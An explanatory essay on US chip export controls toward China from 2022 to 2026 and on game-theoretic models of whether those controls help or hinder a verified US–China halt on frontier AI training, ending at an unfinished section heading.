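# US Chip Export Controls and the Prospects for a Verified AI Halt with China

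## Chip export controls and what a verified AI halt would need

Chip export controls are US rules that ban, or require a license for, selling China advanced AI chips and the equipment used to make them. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses sensitive exports, issued the first broad set in October 2022 and has revised it repeatedly since. A verified halt, which does not yet exist, would be an agreement by the United States and China to stop training AI beyond a set limit, with checks that each side can rely on. People who want such a halt, usually because they think advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, disagree about whether the controls help or hinder their efforts. Inspectors verifying a halt would have to find and count the same chips that the controls restrict.

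Developers train an AI model by running enormous numbers of calculations over data. Compute is the computing power needed to train a model and to run it once it is finished. How much compute a developer has depends mainly on the number and quality of its chips, but also on how long they run. At equal efficiency, 100,000 chips running for 90 days perform as many operations as 10,000 identical chips running for 900 days. A chip shortage therefore slows a large training run before it makes one impossible.

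Chips are easier to control than the algorithms, data and skilled engineers that AI developers also need, because they are physical objects made in a small number of factories. Published algorithms can cross borders in seconds, and engineers can change employers. Nvidia, an American company, dominates AI chip design, TSMC of Taiwan manufactures its best chips, and the Dutch firm ASML supplies machines that print the circuits. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024), by two researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, describes this supply chain as narrow and open to monitoring. The narrow supply chain also extends US reach, because BIS claims authority over certain chips that foreign plants make with US technology.

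### The rules of October 2022 and October 2023

On October 7, 2022, BIS announced restrictions on China's ability to buy and make advanced chips (*Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, 2022). Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain high-performance chips, computers containing them, or items bound for a Chinese supercomputer. They also needed one to supply any plant in China that makes chips beyond set thresholds: logic chips (the kind that calculate) with non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometres or below, DRAM working memory at 18 nanometres half-pitch or less, and NAND storage memory with 128 layers or more. Applications to supply Chinese-owned plants faced a "presumption of denial", meaning that applicants should expect a refusal, while officials would decide case by case on plants in China that belong to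 multinationals. US persons also needed a licence to help such plants develop or produce chips.

A companion rule dealt with inspections. BIS sends officials abroad to check that foreign buyers are genuine and use American goods as they promised. If a host government's inaction blocks a check for 60 days, the buyer goes on the Unverified List. After a further 60-day process, it can go on the Entity List, the register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive US goods. Washington was therefore already pressing foreign governments, including China's, to admit inspectors, though the inspections covered only American exports and were not reciprocal.

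On October 17, 2023, BIS closed gaps in its 2022 chip controls. The 2022 rule had identified restricted chips partly by their interconnect bandwidth, the speed at which they exchange data with other chips. BIS, in *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023), dropped that test and restricted any chip that exceeds either the old performance threshold or a new one for performance density, roughly the processing power per unit of chip area. Without the density threshold, buyers could get round a limit on performance per chip by buying more, smaller chips. BIS also required a licence for sales anywhere in the world to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo, so that a Chinese firm could not simply buy through a foreign subsidiary. It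 also extended the controls to more types of chipmaking equipment.

### From the diffusion rule to November 2026

The Biden administration made its last large addition to the controls in January 2025 with the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have sorted the world into tiers for chip licensing and controlled some model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

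By then the new administration had tightened the controls elsewhere. In late 2023 Nvidia had introduced the H20, a chip it could still legally sell in China. The H20 had less raw processing power, which made it poor for training large models, but better memory, which made it good for inference, the running of finished models. On April 9, 2025, the administration sent Nvidia a letter restricting the H20, and in July it reversed itself and promised licences. The research firm Rhodium Group, in *Back to the Future*, its analysis of that July, pointed out that the letter went out on the day US tariffs on Chinese goods rose to 125 percent, and that officials first claimed in July that they had meant the ban as leverage all along. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that the US had reversed the ban in exchange for access to Chinese rare-earth magnets. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had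 earlier told the Senate that there would be no such trade.

The United States explicitly traded a one-year suspension of its affiliates rule for China's suspension of its rare earth licensing regime. The rule, which BIS unveiled on September 29, 2025, extended the restrictions on listed companies to any firm they own by half or more. Reuters cited an estimate that it added 20,000 Chinese firms to the previous 1,300. Within weeks, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce in Busan, South Korea, and the suspension of the rule took effect on November 10, 2025.

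On December 8, 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, with the US government taking 25 percent of the revenue. *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025), a critical brief from the Washington think tank FDD, rated the chip as nearly six times as powerful as the H20. BIS put the decision into effect on January 13, 2026. According to Tang and Tran's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), BIS now reviews applications case by case instead of presuming denial, total shipments to China may not exceed half of equivalent shipments to US users, and the chips must pass through a testing laboratory in the United States, where the government collects its share as a tariff. The paper cites an estimate that the policy would allow sales of just under a million H200s to Chinese buyers. Beijing has so far let only a few companies buy them, in capped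 quantities.

Most of the October 2022 controls were still in place when Xi visited Washington in September 2026. US trade representative Jamieson Greer said the American side had excluded national-security export controls from that week's trade talks (The Korea Times, *Why US chip controls took a back seat at Xi-Trump summit*, 2026).

The affiliates rule remains suspended until January 10, 2027. Bessent announced on September 23 that the Busan truce would run for two more months, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Affiliates Rule Suspension Extended but Uncertainty Remains* (2026). BIS renewed the suspension on November 9 in *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026). The same day, China's commerce ministry announced that it would keep its own export controls on 16 American entities suspended for two months, as Xinhua reported in *China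 extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). The suspension of the affiliates rule is, in the words of the law firm Dechert's title, *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026). BIS has left the text of the rule unchanged, and it comes back into force in January unless BIS acts again.

Ten days after that extension, Washington tightened the controls. Chinese companies had been able to rent time on restricted chips in other countries' data centres. BIS had earlier advised that merely providing computing capacity fell outside its rules, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Since November 19, 2026, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required exporters to get a licence before sending advanced chips to any data centre that they know will supply a significant volume of compute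 to companies based in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure for rating chips. TechCrunch calculated that this equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for US-owned buyers, and formally rescinds the diffusion rule.

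Rhodium Group distinguishes between foundational and transactional export controls. The restrictions on chipmaking equipment, which it calls foundational, have lasted. Washington has traded or suspended others, including limits on chip-design software that it imposed and withdrew in 2025. Rhodium Group could not say with confidence which kind the H20 ban was.

### The purposes officials gave

BIS has consistently given military reasons for its chip export controls. In 2022 it said that China used advanced chips to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to speed up military decisions and to commit human rights abuses. In 2023 it added electronic warfare and signals intelligence. The November 2026 rule is more direct. It aims to undermine the ability of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models, and BIS again cited the military and intelligence uses of such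 models. (The rule uses the term "super intelligence" throughout because an executive order has substituted it for "artificial intelligence".) BIS's press release (2026) described the rule as a way to stop companies from circumventing existing restrictions.

President Biden's national security adviser put the matter differently three weeks before the first rules. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) said that the United States had previously been content to stay a couple of generations ahead in key technologies, on a "sliding scale", but that this was no longer enough. For advanced logic and memory chips, he said, "we must maintain as large of a lead as possible." He was speaking of chip technology, whereas the lead in the argument about AI usually means how many months the most capable US models are ahead of Chinese ones. But a policy of keeping the widest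 possible gap in chips is hard to separate from a policy of keeping a gap in AI. Sullivan also said, referring to the sanctions on Russia, that export controls could impose costs on adversaries as well as prevent sales.

The Trump administration added a commercial purpose. Lutnick defended the H20 sales as a way to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack" and so deny customers to Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips. Tang and Tran conclude that Washington has never settled whether it wants to cap Chinese capability, slow its growth or merely shape the conditions in which it grows. None of these official statements gives obtaining an AI agreement with China as a purpose, and officials said the H20 ban had been for a trade bargain.

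### What a halt would have to establish

No government has adopted a halt as its policy. The September 2026 summit produced a US–China dialogue on AI risks and a communication channel for AI incidents, and neither limits what anyone may train.

A halt also needs much stronger proof of compliance than pacing, which means slowing frontier AI development without stopping it. A company can pace itself, and a government can pace its own companies by making them test models before release. Rough information about the other country is tolerable under pacing, because a rival that moves a little faster than it promised gains only a little. Under a halt, the risk is breakout, a quick return to forbidden development before others can respond. A country that secretly trains past the limit while the other has stopped gains a lead that keeps growing until somebody notices.

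The limit itself would probably be an amount of compute. Scher and Thiergart take as their example a ceiling on the total compute of a training run, because the size of the run is a rough proxy for the danger of the resulting model. They add that an agreement might later have to cover inference and the further training that follows the main run. From their account, the two governments would have to establish the following about each other:

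1. How many AI chips the other side has, and where. The parties would agree on which chips count, as the export rules already do, and declare their stocks. Inspectors would then visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to make sure that none leave.
2. That the declaration is complete. Undeclared chips, those a country holds but does not report, will not turn up in a tour of declared sites. Inspectors would have to watch the factories and follow new chips from there, and smuggling would defeat them.
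3. Which sites could take part in a forbidden run. Small data centres look harmless, but developers can spread one run across many sites. Scher and Thiergart mention groups of about 5,000 chips as a size that could contribute, so inspectors might have to cover fairly small facilities.
4. What the chips at those sites are doing. Operators could keep a register of their work, part of which inspectors would run again in a data centre that both sides trust. Another method is to cap the data that can flow in and out of each group of, say, 128 chips, which leaves enough for answering users' questions and too little for joining a large training run.
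5. That whatever remains unexplained is too small to matter.

The last item is more demanding than it looks. Suppose the forbidden run is the one described earlier, which uses 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours. A country with a million such chips has about 8.8 billion chip-hours available a year. If inspectors accounted for 97 percent of them, the remaining 3 percent, about 260 million chip-hours, would still be enough for the run.

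Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to relying on searches for secret data centres. Hidden buildings may be hard to detect, and distributed training makes any one building less important. Chips are also closer to the activity the agreement forbids, and they come through a supply chain that outsiders can monitor. In 2024, they judged that verification was probably feasible even at short notice, given strong political will, because on-site inspectors can often make up for missing technology. Most of the technical methods, including on-chip monitoring devices, still needed years of research.

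Export-control records would give only a partial count of the chips. They cover what American and allied firms sold, but TrendForce, a market research firm cited by The Korea Times, expects Chinese suppliers to take nearly 80 percent of China's AI server market in 2026. Tang and Tran doubt that the United States can reliably verify who uses even the licensed chips once they are in China. A halt would also bind both countries, so Chinese inspectors would need access to American data centres, which no export rule has involved.

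Scher and Thiergart do think the controls can help, because concentrating chips in fewer countries reduces the number of governments that must take part in a halt. They also accept that a US lead, protected by strong controls and very strong security around model weights, might make an international agreement unnecessary for a time, because Washington could then restrain frontier AI by regulating its own companies. The controls can therefore help bring about a halt or give Washington a reason to do without one, and Beijing has to judge which Washington intends.

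One view is that export controls make it hard enough for China to keep racing that Beijing would accept a verified halt as part of a deal that also eased the controls. The opposing view is that the controls convince Beijing that any halt Washington proposes is meant to keep China behind, so each tightening makes an agreement less likely.

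## When each country would rather halt than race

Both views are about Beijing, but the controls also change what Washington wants. A country that expects to win a race has less reason to stop it. In a simple model, the same American lead can make China more interested in a halt and the United States less interested.

Suppose that each country can either race or halt. If both race, each can expect:

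(its chance of winning × the value of winning) − (the chance of a catastrophe × its cost)

A catastrophe, such as developers losing control of a powerful AI system, harms both countries equally, whichever one causes it. Losing the race has a value of zero. Each country compares how much it values racing with how much it values a mutual halt.

### A worked example

Suppose winning is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −300, and a mutual halt is worth 25 to each country. These figures are invented, and only their relative sizes matter.

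| Risk of catastrophe | US chance of winning | Both race: value to US | Both race: value to China | Racing while the other halts | Mutual halt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 50% | 20 | 20 | 70 | 25 |
| 10% | 80% | 50 | −10 | 70 | 25 |
| 20% | 80% | 20 | −40 | 40 | 25 |
| 30% | 80% | −10 | −70 | 10 | 25 |

At a 10 percent risk and even odds, racing is worth 50 − 30 = 20 to each side, so both prefer a halt. If chip export controls raise the US chance of winning to 80 percent, racing becomes worth 50 to the United States and −10 to China. The United States then prefers to race, while China prefers a halt more strongly. With the same 80 percent odds but a 20 percent risk, racing is again worth only 20 to the United States, and both countries prefer a halt.

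The controls therefore raise the risk of catastrophe that the United States must perceive before it prefers a halt. With even odds of winning the race, that threshold is about 8 percent. With 80 percent odds, it is about 18 percent. China, with only a 20 percent chance of winning, would prefer a halt even if it thought a catastrophe impossible, because without that risk racing is better only above a 25 percent chance of winning.

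A deal may still be possible when the United States would rather race. At a 10 percent risk and 80 percent odds, the two countries together get 40 from racing and 50 from halting. China gains 35 from a halt and the United States loses 25, so a Chinese concession worth between 25 and 35 would leave both better off. In this case, pressure on China leads to a halt only if China can offer something Washington values that much.

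Even when both countries prefer halting to racing, each could still gain by cheating. A country that races while the other halts is sure to win, which is worth 70 at a 10 percent risk and 40 at a 20 percent risk, compared with 25 for complying. Each side would therefore want to verify the other's halt.

In the example, verification turns a secret race back into an open one. Suppose a country caught cheating gains no head start, and the other resumes racing at the old odds. At a 10 percent risk and even odds, inspectors would have to catch more than 90 percent of attempts to remove the incentive to cheat. At a 20 percent risk and an 80 percent chance of an American win, they would have to catch only about 19 percent of Chinese attempts but 75 percent of American ones, because the United States would be going back to a race it expected to win. A halt therefore depends more on inspections in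 the United States as the American lead grows.

### Prisoner's dilemma and stag hunt

People who doubt that a halt is possible often describe the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer a mutual halt to a mutual race. The example is a prisoner's dilemma when the risk is 10 percent and the odds are even, and when the risk is 20 percent and the American odds are 80 percent. When the risk is 10 percent and the American odds are 80 percent, the United States prefers a mutual race to a mutual halt, which game theorists call deadlock.

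The prospects for a halt are better if the race is a stag hunt than if it is a prisoner's dilemma. Two hunters can catch a stag only if they cooperate, while either can catch a rabbit alone. Each prefers to hunt the stag if the other will, and the rabbit if the other won't. A stag hunt has two stable outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection, while a prisoner's dilemma played once has only mutual defection. Inspectors in a stag hunt only need to reassure a country that would rather comply, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma they have to deter one that wants to cheat.

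The example becomes a stag hunt above a 25 percent risk, because even certain victory is then worth less than a halt. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, shows that in general this threshold equals the value of winning divided by the sum of that value and the harm of catastrophe. If catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race becomes a stag hunt at a 10 percent risk. The post replies to the commentator Hunter Ash's claim that a treaty makes sense only if the chance of doom is well above 50 percent. By the post's rule, that would be true only if the value of winning were at least as great as the harm of doom.

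Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) get the same two games from a slightly different choice in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND report. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can replace human thinking in most or all economic and military tasks. In the model, two countries each pursue AGI at a baseline pace or accelerate and neglect safety, and one of them is certain to achieve it. If either accelerates, both suffer a shared harm. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when the expected gain from accelerating alone exceeds that harm. If being first is worth 100 more than being second, and accelerating alone raises a country's chance of being first from 50 to 90 percent, the expected gain is 40. A shared harm of 30 then makes the game a prisoner's dilemma, and a shared harm of 60 makes it a stag hunt, which RAND calls a coordination game.

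RAND also lets the countries choose again each round until AGI arrives. Cooperation is then easier if AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round and steady development brings large benefits in the meantime, because each country can punish the other's acceleration by accelerating too. That only works if each country can see what the other is doing. The two countries in RAND's model are identical, so neither leads and the model cannot show the effect of a wider lead.

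*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by people who want the United States to race. They believe that artificial superintelligence (ASI), AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental tasks, would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments are informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these beliefs imply racing is extremely dangerous. A rival facing permanent military inferiority might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. A system that could defeat great powers would also threaten the country that built it if that country lost control of it. Whoever did control it would have the same overwhelming power over their own citizens. Both countries should therefore prefer mutual restraint, which makes the race a stag hunt,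 or "trust dilemma".

Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could be "far from perfect" and still enable cooperation. In their illustrative payoffs, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these payoffs, holding back is the better choice for a country that thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will comply.

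The worked example requires much more confidence. At a 30 percent risk and even odds of winning, each country would need to be about 77 percent sure that the other would comply. If the United States had an 80 percent chance of winning, it would need to be 84 percent sure and China only 57 percent, because the United States would give up a better chance of winning if it halted and China cheated. At a 40 percent risk, those figures fall to 64 and 31 percent. Greater danger makes weaker verification tolerable, as Katzke and Futerman argue, but how weak depends heavily on the payoffs, and a country needs more confidence when it is ahead.

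Their paper also illustrates why restraint can fail between countries that both fear extinction. In its example, Washington sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of its own ASI and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If Washington thinks Chinese domination would be as bad as losing control, it builds. To change that decision, verification would have to cut the 20 percent to below 10.

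### A leader that pauses and a laggard that races

The most detailed model of how a lead affects a halt comes from Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, a preprint from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) that has not had peer review. FLI campaigns for a ban on superintelligence until it can be built safely. The preprint covers a race to ASI between a frontrunner and a laggard, and has four parameters:

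- The capability gap, which combines computing power, research progress and economic size.
- The winner's advantage, from 0 if losing safely is as good as winning to 1 if the winner takes everything.
- The cost of uncontrolled ASI, measured against the value of a safe win, which can be greater than 1.
- Technological uncertainty about whether and when anyone can build ASI. When it is low, a small gap almost decides the race.

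Each country can race or pause. Racing carries a 15 percent chance of catastrophe if the country wins, while pausing carries none. A country that races is also faster than a rival that pauses. The 15 percent figure was chosen after a review of surveys of AI researchers.

Depending on the parameters, the countries end up in one of four situations. In Safe Harmony, catastrophe looks so harmful that both pause. In Preemption, both race because each fears the other's victory more than catastrophe. This is most likely when they are nearly level. In Trust, which is a stag hunt, both prefer a mutual pause but each fears pausing alone. In Subversion, the frontrunner pauses because it is likely to win anyway, and the laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake.

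Subversion ends when the laggard's estimate of the cost of catastrophe passes a threshold:

threshold = (W ÷ 0.15) × (1 − e^(−0.15 ÷ σ)) × P − 1

Here W is the winner's advantage, σ is the technological uncertainty and P is the frontrunner's chance of winning if both pause. The worked example assumes a winner-takes-all race with low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) and a catastrophe three times as bad as winning is good. At even odds the threshold is about 1.6, well below 3, so the countries are in Trust. If the frontrunner's chance is 80 percent, the threshold is about 3.1 and they are narrowly in Subversion. Racing against a paused leader raises the laggard's chance of winning from 20 to 53 percent. If winning is worth 100, racing is worth about 21 to the laggard after allowing for catastrophe, and pausing is worth 20.

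The columnist Aditya Sinha argued in The New Indian Express that a laggard stops racing once it fears catastrophe enough, and that cutting off its chips does not bring it to that point. Roussel and colleagues do not discuss chip controls, but their formula supports his argument. Fewer chips would widen the gap and raise the threshold, so China would have to fear catastrophe more before it agreed to pause. A smaller gap or a smaller winner's advantage would lower the threshold.

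Supporters of the controls can also draw on the same formulas, because a wide lead makes the laggard less willing to pause but also makes its refusal less dangerous. If the frontrunner's chance of winning is 99 percent, the laggard still races, but it wins only about 4 percent of the time. The chance of catastrophe is then less than 1 percent, compared with about 8 percent when the frontrunner's chance of winning is 80 percent.

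China wanted the halt in the worked example, but the preprint's laggard refuses it because the preprint's "pause" does not stop the race. Somebody still wins after a mutual pause, usually the frontrunner, so a laggard with a 20 percent chance of winning gets a payoff of only 20 from pausing. In the worked example, a halt gives both countries 25, however far apart they are. A government that expects the race to resume after the halt with its rival still ahead is closer to the preprint's laggard.

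### Whether a lead makes the leader careful

The analysis so far has assumed that the risk of catastrophe does not depend on the size of the lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) drops that assumption. In its model, teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each can go faster by cutting safety, but none can halt. A team's safety level, from 0 to 1, is the chance that it avoids disaster if it wins. Enmity, also from 0 to 1, measures how much a team minds a rival's success; at 1, the team considers that success as bad as a disaster.

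When all teams know each other's capabilities, the leading team's safety equals its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. To overtake, the second team must cut its safety below the leader's by more than the lead. The leader therefore takes as much care as it can without making that extra risk worthwhile for the second team. With a lead of 0.3 and enmity of 0.6, the leader's safety is 0.5, which means a 50 percent chance of disaster. Doubling the lead to 0.6 removes the danger if enmity stays the same, but leaves a 40 percent risk if enmity rises to 1.

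Export controls could plausibly widen the US lead while making China more hostile. Even where a wider lead makes the United States safer, it weakens the American case for a halt. If the 80 percent odds in the worked example came with a risk of 5 percent instead of 10, racing would be worth 65 to the United States, up from 50.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) has a similar condition on hostility. In its model, a laggard that is weak or only moderately adversarial does not use a risky technology unless it catches up with the leader. If the rivals are highly adversarial, the laggard may use it while still behind. In *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the laggard gives up one kind of technology in exchange for the leader's other discoveries. When being ahead is very valuable, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between leader and laggard is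 within certain limits.

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), volunteers played a two-person race with a prize for whoever got furthest. A safe choice moved a player one step, and an unsafe choice moved them a step and a half. Players who fell behind chose unsafe development more often. But a setback could take away a winner's payoff without affecting the other player, so the experiment is weak evidence of how a government would behave if its risk-taking could destroy its own country as well as its rival's.

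### The assumptions behind the results

All these models depend on how much winning is worth. In the worked example, doubling that value from 100 to 200 raises the risk at which the prisoner's dilemma becomes a stag hunt from 25 to 58 percent. Sinha quotes Trump saying that "Whoever wins AI, wins" and Bessent saying of a Chinese lead that "nothing else would matter". He reads these remarks as putting the winner's advantage at its maximum, which leaves the least room for an agreement.

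Most of the models also assume that a short lead can be decisive. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a model of a US–China pause, an agreement between equals holds only if a country that breaks out needs a lead of some minimum length to win. If a cheat needs a year's lead and inspectors detect the cheating in a month, racing alone is worth much less than the 70 in the example.

Models differ on whether rivals should know each other's capabilities. Armstrong and colleagues find that more information generally increases the danger, because teams that learn they are close cut safety to get ahead. Their teams choose only once, so they cannot make restraint conditional on a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that keep adjusting their speed, and suggest that the results might apply to the United States and China. Because the firms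 can respond to each other, this model is closer to the position of two governments under a monitored agreement. In the firms' pacing strategy, the one behind keeps racing while the one ahead eventually pauses until its rival or safety research catches up, which also affects the size of the lead. Only racing is stable when the danger is low and only pacing when it is high, while either can be stable in between. Hidden capabilities make pacing harder in this model, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival responds.

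Governments act on the risk they perceive, and the United States and China may perceive it differently. Roussel and colleagues argue that concern is rising, citing open letters, polls of Americans and new government safety institutes. Little of that evidence is about the Chinese government, whose view of the risk determines when Subversion ends. They also acknowledge that treating countries as single rational actors leaves out domestic politics, such as a president who wants results before the next election.

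The worked example assumes that a halt is worth 25 to both countries. At a 10 percent risk, the controls lower what China can expect from racing from 20 to −10. Critics say that they also lower what China expects from halting, because Beijing comes to see the halt as a way of keeping it behind. China would still prefer the halt unless the halt's value to Beijing fell below −10.

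## The case that pressure brings China to negotiate

The United States has leverage over China if refusing a deal would leave Beijing worse off than accepting it. Harm that China suffers either way adds no leverage. In the worked example, at a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, refusing a halt leaves China 5 worse off without the controls and 35 worse off with them. But if Beijing expects the controls to continue after a halt, and this makes the halt worth 30 less to it, refusing still leaves it 5 worse off, however much damage the controls do.

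### McGuire's argument for maximum pressure

Chris McGuire, a senior fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, has set out in detail why he thinks pressure would work. He led AI policy towards China on President Biden's National Security Council, and before that he was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia. Shortly before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, urged Washington to combine a dialogue on AI safety with "maximum pressure", meaning export controls with every loophole closed. He reasons as follows:

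1. Beijing cares more about catching up with the United States than about dangers the two countries share, such as terrorists using an AI model to develop a biological weapon.
2. China will not accept limits that matter while it thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. It is only about eight months behind, a gap it believes it can close.
3. Tighter controls could widen the US lead to 18 or 24 months. They would stop China from buying American chips, smuggling them, renting them abroad or making its own with American technology.
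4. If China saw itself far behind and falling further, and saw American AI as a grave threat, it would welcome talks that put even modest limits on that AI. It would also keep its promises, for fear that Washington would use its better models to catch it cheating and retaliate.

McGuire rejects two alternatives. If Washington loosened the controls and let China catch up, it would have to hope that Beijing kept its word and did not use its new capabilities against the United States. If Washington kept the current controls, it would be waiting for a disaster to change Beijing's mind. He points out that US–Soviet nuclear talks achieved nothing of substance until the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Nine months later, the two countries had agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests. Chinese leaders have never had such a scare, and McGuire does not want to depend on an AI disaster to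 bring them to negotiate.

He does not consider offering to ease the controls in exchange for verified limits, and he wants to keep the controls out of the safety talks. He therefore cannot use a promise of chips as leverage. His deal would offer Beijing restraint on American AI, and the controls are supposed to make Beijing want that restraint more.

Anthropic, the American company that develops the Claude models, made a similar but weaker claim the same month in *2028* (2026), which describes two possible futures. In one, Washington closes the loopholes and stops Chinese developers from "distilling" American models, which means using fake accounts to collect the models' answers and training new models on them. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead in 2028, and the United States has "significant leverage" over Beijing on AI governance, among other issues. In the other, Chinese models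 are only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without enough safety testing, and governments hesitate to regulate for fear of losing ground.

Anthropic supports talks with Chinese AI experts and thinks they would go best if the United States had a large advantage. It does not say what agreement that advantage would help secure, and it does not propose a halt. Its main reason for wanting a lead is to prevent authoritarian governments from setting the rules for AI. The company also competes with the Chinese developers that the controls hold back. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* noted that Anthropic published the paper during Trump's Beijing visit, while Congress was debating the controls.

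### What Beijing wants

McGuire infers Beijing's priorities mainly from its conduct. He says Chinese diplomats used the only official AI dialogue under Biden, in 2024, to complain about the chip controls, and that Chinese military strategists regard arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages. This is good evidence that Beijing wants the controls lifted, but weaker evidence that it would refuse limits in return, because McGuire describes no occasion when Washington offered that exchange.

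Beijing may also want American chips less than it did. MLex's *Xi, Trump sidestep chip curbs while reviving AI security talks* (2026) reports that the controls were absent from the May summit partly because China felt less urgency about relief as it built up its own industry. In November, Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200s. Lower demand would weaken a plan to trade chips for a halt, but it matters less to McGuire's plan, which depends on Beijing fearing American AI.

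McGuire doubted that the two countries would extend their 2024 agreement that humans, not AI, must make any decision to use nuclear weapons to other military uses. He called nuclear weapons "likely a class of one" because neither country would willingly give up AI's advantages elsewhere in its armed forces. According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed in November 2026 that no major military operation should begin without human involvement (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). This counts only slightly against McGuire, because the agreement leaves both countries free to use AI in planning and fighting, and Bessent described no way of checking compliance.

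The claim that China will not stop while it thinks it can catch up resembles Subversion in the model by Roussel and colleagues. But McGuire's policy would worsen China's odds and make American AI more frightening, and in that model both changes would make Beijing less willing to pause. His best answer is that the model's pause leaves the leader on course to win, whereas his agreement would limit the leader.

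### From 8 months to 18 or 24

McGuire supports his estimate of the wider lead by saying that China will produce only about 2 percent as much AI computing power as American firms in 2026, but he does not show how that gap translates into a lead measured in months. Anthropic's estimate of 12 to 24 months is also a judgment rather than a calculation.

Access to chips may be only part of the reason China stays close to the US in AI. Li Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* models a follower that is six months behind and gets about four-fifths of its initial progress by absorbing the leader's ideas. It would need 12 months to catch a leader that had stopped, because it has less to copy as it gets closer. Slowing either the follower's own research or its copying by a tenth adds about 0.6 months. Halving the rate of copying adds 2.9 months, while slowing its own research by a quarter adds 1.5. Gan chose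 the inputs to match a published scenario and did not measure how much China copies, but the results suggest that chip controls would work much better alongside measures against theft and distillation. Anthropic recommends both. An expert comment on Wired-Gov, *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), argues that controls on hardware alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

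### How a country far behind might respond

China could respond to a wider gap without negotiating. By McGuire's own account, it already responds to being behind by smuggling chips and copying American models, and a wider gap would make each copied model more valuable. China could also make more of its own chips. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, warns in ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* that the controls may encourage China to develop advanced chips and supply chains that future controls cannot reach.

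Ding thinks AI will take a decade or more to change the balance of power, as electricity did, which would give China time to replace American chips. McGuire thinks AI is advancing so fast that a lead of 18 to 24 months would be "an eternity". Pressure is therefore more likely to produce a deal if AI becomes decisive within a few years. If Ding is right, Washington may use up its leverage before it has much to gain from an agreement.

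Beijing could also threaten war. In a scenario by Scher and Thiergart, the United States has about 80 percent of the world's AI chips and a model that can do almost all remote work. China fears that the model will rapidly improve itself and threatens to attack if development continues. To avoid a war that might turn nuclear, the two governments agree to slow American AI and to monitor mostly the United States. China might also receive older models or a share of the economic gains.

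In this scenario, McGuire is right that a China far behind would want limits on American AI. But China gets those limits by threatening force, so Beijing has the leverage. The scenario also includes the kind of crisis that McGuire does not want to wait for, and a policy designed to make Beijing fear American AI could cause one. He could reply that attacking a stronger country would be an enormous risk for China, and that Beijing would probably seek a deal first.

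China has retaliated against milder pressure too. It imposed rare earth controls in response to the affiliates rule, then suspended them under the Busan truce. Rhodium Group read the earlier reversal of the H20 ban as an implicit acknowledgement that China's own pressure worked, including its licences for raw materials and its antitrust investigations of American companies. In CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*, an analyst said that a bill now before Congress to restrict sales of chipmaking equipment would be "a pretty big red line" for Beijing.

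Pressure did lead to negotiations in 2025, but they were about the two countries' trade restrictions, and neither government had to limit its AI. McGuire can answer that Washington has never kept up the pressure long enough to test his prediction, and that China would have more reason to discuss AI itself if American models were two years ahead.

### Why the United States would accept limits

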